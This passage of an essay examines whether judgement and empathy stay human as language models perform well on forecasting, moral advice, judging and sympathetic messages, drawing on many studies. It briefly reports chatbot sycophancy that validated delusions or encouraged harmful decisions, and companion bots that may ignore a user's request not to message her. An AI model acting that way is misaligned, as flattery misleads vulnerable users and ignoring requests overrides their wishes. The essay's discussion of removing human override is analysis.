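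Forecasting is closer to what people ordinarily call judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called his 2005 study of forecasters *Expert Political Judgment*. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that occurs scores 0.04, and lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records, and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Forecasters have to weigh scattered and conflicting evidence without a formula, so machines already have a skill that many people would have counted as judgement. They do not yet have judgement in the economists' sense, because a forecast supplies *p* but not *b* or *c*.

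Moral advice concerns values. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate his and GPT-4o's answers to dilemmas from the column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

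The study measured *perceived* expertise, as its title implies. Such dilemmas have no answer key, and readers may partly reward fluent, agreeable prose. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, after all, trusted a chatbot's wrong answers. But we also choose human advisers largely by how sensible their advice seems to us. Anyone who dismisses these ratings should explain what would be better evidence that Appiah gives good advice.

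### Machines on the bench

Judges were one of Weizenbaum's examples. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave more like the judges by changing its instructions.

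*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up paper, used another experiment with federal judges, who decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so about half the time.

These results don't establish that either model was the better judge. If judging means applying the law, the models clearly did better. The judges' sympathy was for legally irrelevant features of the defendant, and a less likeable defendant would have good reason to object to it. But legal systems give judges some discretion because rules written in advance produce harsh results in cases nobody foresaw, and a judge who never departs from the rules will follow them in those cases too. Who did better depends on how much discretion we want judges to have, and we can't determine that from the experiments.

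Other research has found failures that are hard to defend on any view of judgement. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about him.

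The reasons for and against reporting the colleague are the same in both questions. A model that changes its advice is therefore responding to something other than those reasons, much as the diagnostic aid responded to the printed letter. Newer models may have lost this bias, since Cheung and colleagues traced it largely to the way companies turn a language model into a chatbot. Their method will remain useful because it lets researchers find faults in moral advice without first agreeing on the right answers.

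### Good answers and real judging

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model could perform well by reproducing discussions of similar cases, so they recommend testing it with unfamiliar cases and with small changes to a case, only some of which should change the answer.

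Experiments can therefore test part of the claim that machines "do not really judge". If it means that they respond to surface features, experiments can support it, as they did for the models that kept saying no, and better models could overturn it. But if it means that nothing matters to them, as Smith thought, a model that passed every such test would still fall short, because the tests measure what a system responds to, not whether it has any stake in the result.

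That may not matter much to a patient who only wants to know whether to have the operation, but it matters more when the decision-maker has to answer for the result. A doctor who has misjudged a case can regret it, apologise and practise differently because of what happened to this patient. A company can retrain its model after an error, but few patients would accept that as the same thing.

### The final say

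Evidence that machines are competent can't settle on its own whether they should have the final say, but it can make refusing harder to justify. Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions humans can't override. He thought there would be a persuasive case for removing the override if computers drove much more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them. The same reasoning applies to a doctor whose corrections to an accurate aid's output add more errors than they remove.

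That case is strongest for predictions, where somebody can count the errors, and weaker for the values of *b* and *c*. If the doctor replaces the aid's 10 per cent with 30 per cent on a hunch, she is probably making a mistake. A patient who says she would rather risk the disease than the treatment may regret it later, but she has not overruled a more accurate instrument. So in some settings people could give up the final say over the probability and still decide the values of *b* and *c* themselves.

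A legal dispute doesn't divide so neatly, because the parties disagree about the values too, and the court has to impose a decision on someone who rejects the values behind it. Weizenbaum's complaint about "what the machine says" is strongest here. A person who loses her case needs somebody she can ask for reasons, and who can change the result if the reasons are bad. An appeal to a human judge might meet this need even if a machine gave the first ruling, as long as the judge did more than confirm it.

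### A capacity nobody practises

Even if judgement remains distinctively human, people could still lose it. Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, argued that policy questions become technical ones when organisations introduce computer systems. People then have fewer occasions for independent judgement, because they analyse means instead of exploring ends. A manufacturer could unintentionally do this to the doctor by building a 5 per cent threshold into the aid, so that the screen shows "treat" instead of "10 per cent". Someone has still decided that the benefit is worth 19 times the harm, but neither the doctor nor the patient has any occasion to think about it.

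The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the possible result moral deskilling. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) compares moral skills with the skills artisans lost when machines took over their work. Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly facing situations that call for it and learning from how they respond. Someone who seldom has to weigh one person's interests against another's may know the right principles but apply them badly. Her examples include soldiers whose weapons make more of the decisions about force.

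Her concern differs from Smith's fear that people will lower their expectations. A hospital might value judgement as highly as ever, appoint the doctor to exercise it, and find after ten years that she no longer can. The hospital would then have lost its main reason for keeping her in charge.

Direct evidence for moral deskilling is scarce. The Polish endoscopists seem to have got worse at finding growths without software, but that is a perceptual skill. Moral skills may be more durable because people also practise them at home and among friends. Vallor also accepts that technology could improve moral skills. A chatbot that asked a medical student why she had ranked two patients as she did, then argued for the opposite ranking, might give her more practice than a busy ward does.

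Doctors practise weighing benefit against harm every day if they ask each patient what she most wants to avoid, and settle on a rough threshold with her, before looking at the aid's recommendation. If they look first, they may only practise explaining a decision the manufacturer has already made. The conversation with the patient takes perhaps five minutes, and a clinic that bought the aid to save time will be tempted to skip it.

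## Does empathy stay human when machines express it better?

If a doctor has no time to ask a patient what she most wants to avoid, the clinic could have a chatbot ask instead. Many people would object that the doctor is supposed to care about the answer. The Topol Review, a 2019 report on health technology for the British government, similarly called empathy and compassion essential human skills that AI cannot replicate, according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since asked thousands of people to rate sympathetic messages from humans and from language models, and the models' messages have usually scored higher.

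### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into cognitive, affective and motivational parts, as *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) sets out. Suppose a patient is afraid of an operation. Her doctor shows cognitive empathy if she recognises the fear and understands what it is about. She has affective empathy if she feels some of the fear herself, while knowing it is the patient's. She has motivational empathy if she cares enough to want to help, and perhaps stays late to introduce the patient to the anaesthetist. A person can have one of these without the others. A skilled confidence trickster, for example, understands his victim's feelings but doesn't want to help.

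Feeling empathy is also different from expressing it. A tired doctor may say "that must be frightening" out of habit, while another may say nothing to a patient but lie awake worrying about them. According to the 2024 paper, software is likely to do well at recognising emotions, but current AI lacks the other two parts of empathy because it does not share in joy or sorrow. Current AI can still write sentences that express all three parts.

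Claims about "empathic AI" are hard to interpret. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everyone defines empathy differently. He wants researchers to specify whether a machine's messages show that it has understood someone or that it has compassion for them. Nearly all the experiments measure how empathic a message seems to its readers, so their evidence is about the expression of empathy.

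### Machines often write the better message

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared human and machine replies in four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short personal accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5.

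In the first experiment, the human replies came from five people the research team had picked as the most compassionate of ten. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the humans 3.50. In the third experiment, the humans were crisis helpline volunteers, and the gap was about the same (4.08 to 3.47). GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Only five helpline volunteers took part, and they are trained for telephone calls, in which they can hear a caller's voice and ask questions, which is a different skill from writing a single reply to a stranger's paragraph.

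Studies in medicine have found similar results. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. The researchers could pool data from 13 of the 15 studies, and in these ChatGPT scored higher by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If we picked one chatbot reply and one health professional's reply at random, raters would find the chatbot's more empathic about 73 per cent of the time.

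The studies behind that average varied widely, from a lead of 0.99 for human dermatologists to one of 2.08 for a chatbot that answered patients' complaints. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. The remaining study used an established questionnaire and found the smallest lead for a chatbot, 0.15, though it covered only four patient emails. Several studies took their human replies from Reddit, an online forum where doctors answer strangers for free and have little reason to write at length. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not score significantly differently from theirs.

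Part of the machine's advantage is probably time. A doctor with 40 messages to answer before lunch writes three sentences, while a chatbot can produce three paragraphs in a few seconds. This makes the comparison unfair to doctors as people, but it may still accurately describe what patients receive.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers another explanation, described in an article from the Association for Psychological Science. He thinks language models do something like averaging the vast number of consoling messages people have written. When hundreds of people guessed an animal's weight at a livestock fair in 1906, their guesses varied widely, but the average was remarkably close. Similarly, one person may be too brisk and another may talk about himself, but a model that has learned from all of them tends to leave out such faults. On this account, the empathy readers admire in the reply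 is human empathy, drawn from many people's messages.

### What the label changes

People respond differently to the same words when they believe a machine wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by a language model, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. These participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect persisted across different models, reply lengths and delays.

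Whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most for the parts of empathy that machines lack. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from a co-author's institute, describes a set of studies that varied what the replies emphasised. When a reply mainly showed understanding, people rated it almost the same under either label. When it emphasised shared feeling or concern, they rated it higher if they thought it came from a human. This seems reasonable, because "you sound torn between relief and guilt" can be accurate whoever wrote it, but "my heart aches for you" is false if the writer has no feelings.

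In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a much smaller label effect. They ran two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, on advice to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-4. In the first experiment, each participant rated five texts and was told that all were by humans, that all were by AI, or nothing about their source. The table gives the average ratings out of 5 for the two labelled groups.

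| Rating | Human text, labelled human | Human text, labelled AI | GPT-4 text, labelled human | GPT-4 text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Affective empathy | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

GPT-4's texts scored significantly higher on everything except affective empathy, where the difference was not significant. The AI label lowered every average by only 0.04 to 0.22 points, and none of these effects met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The effect on overall quality (p = 0.038) would have met the usual threshold of 0.05, so it seems more accurate to say that the label had a small effect than that it had none.

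One likely reason for the difference is that Rubin's participants had written about their own troubles, while Festor's judged advice to somebody else. A reader who doesn't need comfort may care less about whether the writer means it. Festor and colleagues had also chosen texts that earlier readers thought especially human, and had told GPT-4 to sound human. But being an onlooker can't be the whole explanation, because Ovsyannikova's participants were onlookers too, and in the experiment with helpline volunteers, labels cut GPT-4's lead from 0.83 points to 0.38. Those participants saw human and machine replies side by side, which may have made the labels harder to ignore.

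*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, concludes that people rate machine-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate text as less empathic when they think a machine wrote it. Michael Inzlicht, who has defended empathic AI, and Anat Perry, one of its best-known critics, both co-wrote the review, and their agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible.

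The two effects work in opposite directions, and which is larger varies between studies. With honest labels, GPT-4 was still rated higher than the helpline volunteers. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, people felt equally heard by a chatbot and by a human once they knew which was which. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports on a study of therapy transcripts in which readers rated the human text much higher than the AI text after learning the sources. A company that advertises its chatbot as "more empathic than a doctor" is therefore probably relying on results from people who didn't know which text came from a machine.

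### Why choose the lower-rated reply?

In most of these studies, the researchers decided who would reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports what happened when participants could choose. In each of four studies, they chose a human reply over an AI one between 57 and 62 per cent of the time. They then received a correctly labelled reply from the source they had chosen. On average, they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

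The fourth study is the most realistic. In it, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. About eight hours later, they began to receive real replies to one or two of their situations. The AI replies scored only 0.26 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for feeling heard. The AI's lead in empathy was 0.83 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only 0.18 when crisis responders and other people picked for their skill wrote them.

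Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI only for situations they thought would suit it. The human writers were also strangers, so we can't tell from the study whether participants would rate a chatbot's reply higher than one from someone they knew, such as a sister.

People can have good reasons to choose a reply that they expect to be worse, though Wenger and colleagues call the result a paradox. Someone whose father has just died may want another person to know about it, and a machine reply can't provide that, however well it is worded. Rubin's participants often preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get one from AI at once, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would have waited days or weeks. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some chose to wait just so that a human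 would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

Many people do not share this preference for humans, however. In Wenger's fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most of their situations, and another quarter chose AI and humans equally often. A participant in *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, said they did not want to tell a human doctor certain things for fear of being judged.

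### Beyond a single reply

We can't tell whether a message helped someone from a rating they gave a minute after reading it. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother and writes that he never listens. A chatbot replies that her feelings are completely valid, while a friend asks whether she has listened to him. She would probably rate the chatbot higher that evening. A month later, she may be glad that the friend's question led her to ring her brother. The Association for Psychological Science's article reports that Ong and Thornton both worry about chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. In extreme cases, chatbots have validated delusions or encouraged harmful decisions.

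Care also depends on things that a single reply leaves out. A nurse who has looked after a patient for a week may notice that he has stopped joking, and she can sit with him or hold his hand. Only two of Howcroft's 15 studies had professionals answer their own patients with access to their records, and none had the person who needed help rate the reply. The researchers are uncertain whether the differences in ratings affect patients' health.

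Surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 per cent of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or advice about mental health. In a four-week trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

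For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner, and the relationships had lasted from three months to two years. These companions can keep long-term memories and message the user first. For example, a timer might start the software while the user is at work, and the model might then write a diary entry about waiting for her and send her a message.

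To the user, such a message looks like motivational empathy, because the companion seems to have thought of her without being asked. The women had set this up themselves and understood how it worked, but they still felt that the companion was making choices of its own. Knowing how it worked evidently wasn't enough to stop them from responding to it as a person. They had sought out such relationships, so we can't assume that most people would react the same way.

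Feng, Xiao and Shen also inspected twelve open-source projects and found that they differ in how they handle requests such as "don't message me tonight." Some companions enforce the request in code. Others only pass it to the language model as an instruction, which the model may not follow. The user can't tell from the conversation which kind she has. A companion that ignores the request fails the tracking condition. Companions were also more likely than ordinary assistants to record a refusal as an event in the relationship.

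Shastry and Gray (2026) report in *Go Cry to Gpt*, a conference abstract, that people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting others to ChatGPT. They also asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting people themselves. The abstract gives no figures, so we don't know how large these effects were. If they are substantial, a lonely person with a good chatbot may get fewer calls from friends who assume the chatbot is looking after her.

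### Does empathy require feeling?

Some philosophers would deny that chatbots empathise, even if using them turned out to be good for people in the long run. In a 2022 paper on health care, Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued that empathic AI faces obstacles of principle that better engineering won't remove. In their view, empathy in care requires feeling. Halpern had long argued that a doctor's emotions help her understand a patient by directing her attention to what matters to him. For instance, a doctor who feels uneasy when a patient laughs off his symptoms may ask one more question and learn that his father died of the same disease.

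*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the plan for a research review, points out that this is a stricter standard than health care normally uses. Medical definitions usually require a clinician to understand the patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. A machine could plausibly meet this definition, and a doctor who meets it without feeling anything usually counts as empathic.

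If Halpern is right about attention, however, the feeling also helps a good doctor notice things, and a machine without it should miss some of them. The existing experiments test this poorly because most give the machine a written account that already contains everything it needs, and a patient who laughs off his symptoms doesn't write one. A better test would let doctors and chatbots talk to patients who are reluctant to say what worries them, and compare how often each finds out. If chatbots did as well as doctors, feeling would not be necessary for understanding, though it might still be valuable in other ways.

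Perry defends human empathy on different grounds, arguing that it shows we matter to the person offering it, because empathy takes effort and people have limited time and attention. A machine's sympathetic message doesn't show this, since the machine can send the same message to a million people at once.

We can treat this as a question of evidence. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that her doctor cares about her and that she doesn't. A long, thoughtful reply takes 20 minutes to write. Doctors who care write one 60 per cent of the time, and doctors who don't care do so 10 per cent of the time. If the patient receives such a reply, the probability that her doctor cares rises from 50 per cent to

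0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 per cent.

If software writes these replies in seconds and both kinds of doctor send one 90 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because either kind is equally likely to have sent the reply. A doctor who still writes every word herself also loses, because her patient can't tell that she did. Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect when participants suspected that AI had helped with a reply labelled as human. They rated the reply as less empathic, although nobody had told them to suspect anything.

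Wenger and colleagues found partial support for Perry's view. The more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have judged effort from the text, or answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, people do not automatically discount a machine's message because it was easy to produce.

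In their 2024 article *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom argue that machine empathy may be worth having if it makes people feel comforted and understood, whatever happens inside the machine. Human empathy is seriously limited because it tires people out and because they give more of it to those they already love than to strangers. A chatbot's replies stay equally patient however many users it has already talked to.

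This is a good answer to anyone who says machine empathy is worthless. A patient who feels calmer at two in the morning after talking to what she knows is a chatbot has gained something. But it doesn't answer Perry, because being comforted is different from mattering to someone. If the patient believes the chatbot worries about her, she is mistaken, however much better she feels. Human empathy can also start a relationship in which she can ask for help again and may be asked for it herself.

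Perry's point is weaker for much of professional care, because patients lose less when a machine supplies sympathy that was already routine. A receptionist may say she is sorry about the wait 50 times a day, and patients don't take it as a sign of special concern.

In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object that critics such as Perry judge artificial empathy by today's systems, and suggest that people may come to accept it as genuine as the technology improves. They may be right about people's attitudes, but such acceptance wouldn't mean that the machine felt anything or, in Brian Cantwell Smith's sense, was committed to anyone.

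### Which parts of care need someone who cares?

For each task, a clinic could ask what a patient would lose if she learned that nobody had felt anything when her message was written. She would lose very little if the message kindly explained a normal blood test result, reminded her to take her tablets, or helped her prepare questions for an appointment. In these cases a considerate tone makes the information easier to take in, and a machine can provide that tone.

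An apology is at the other extreme. If the hospital missed her husband's pneumonia, she wants someone to recognise what happened, regret it and answer for it. A chatbot's apology does none of this, however well worded, and she might well find it insulting. Yet Howcroft and colleagues found that a chatbot's largest lead was in replies to complaints. The raters had not made the complaints themselves, so they could judge the wording without needing anyone to be sorry. A hospital that relied on such ratings might automate apologies first, when they should probably be among the last things it automates.

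Many tasks fall between these extremes. Telling a patient that her cancer has returned requires clear, gentle language, which a machine could help to prepare. It also requires someone who can see that she has stopped listening, and who will still be there next week. *Why care resists coding* (2026) distinguishes three roles for AI in care. In AI-assisted care, software supports clinicians who remain answerable for what they tell the patient. In AI-mediated care, it structures or filters their contact with the patient. In AI-substitutive care, it replaces part of that contact. The paper's objections apply mainly to substitution, and to a lesser extent to mediation.

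Howcroft and colleagues suggest that doctors could write the content of their messages and have AI improve the tone. The Association for Psychological Science's article describes a test of a similar idea on a mental health platform, where volunteers who received AI suggestions often wrote messages that people found more empathic. Such help makes sense for doctors who care but write badly, though it mostly hides the indifference of those who don't care.

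Machines can also affect care by taking over physical tasks. If a robotic arm feeds a woman with paralysis, her carer no longer has to hold the fork and could spend the meal talking with her. But whoever pays for the carer may decide the visit is no longer needed. Some people get most of their company from those who come to help with practical tasks, so a service that automates this help should check what happens to the visits.

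### Should the patient know?

Patients care about who is writing to them, and many would choose a person if they could. Labels make machine messages less comforting, but a clinic that leaves them off makes that choice for its patients. It also gives them a reason to doubt every message, including those its doctors write themselves. ScienceBlog quotes Perry warning that the emotional connection may begin to disappear as people come to assume that AI wrote everything.

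Telling people that a reply came from AI also seems to reduce their comfort less than one might fear. Readers who knew the sources still found GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of helpline volunteers, and Wenger's participants felt heard by a chatbot they had knowingly chosen. A patient who is told the truth may feel somewhat less comforted, but she can trust that comfort because she hasn't been misled about its source.

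Lawmakers have begun by regulating companion chatbots. Feng, Xiao and Shen note that California passed a law in October 2025 that sets disclosure and safety requirements for them. But the women they interviewed had always known that their companions were software. Disclosure protects people from deception, but it doesn't keep them from becoming attached to something they know is a machine.

A label such as "AI-assisted" is too vague for messages that a doctor writes with software. It would cover both a doctor who thought about a patient's letter for ten minutes and used software to correct her grammar, and one who sent the reply without reading it or the letter. Patients mainly need to know whether a person has read their letter and whom they can ask about the reply. A clinic could include both facts in one line at the end of the message, provided they are true: "Dr Shah has read your letter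 and approved this reply, which software helped to write."
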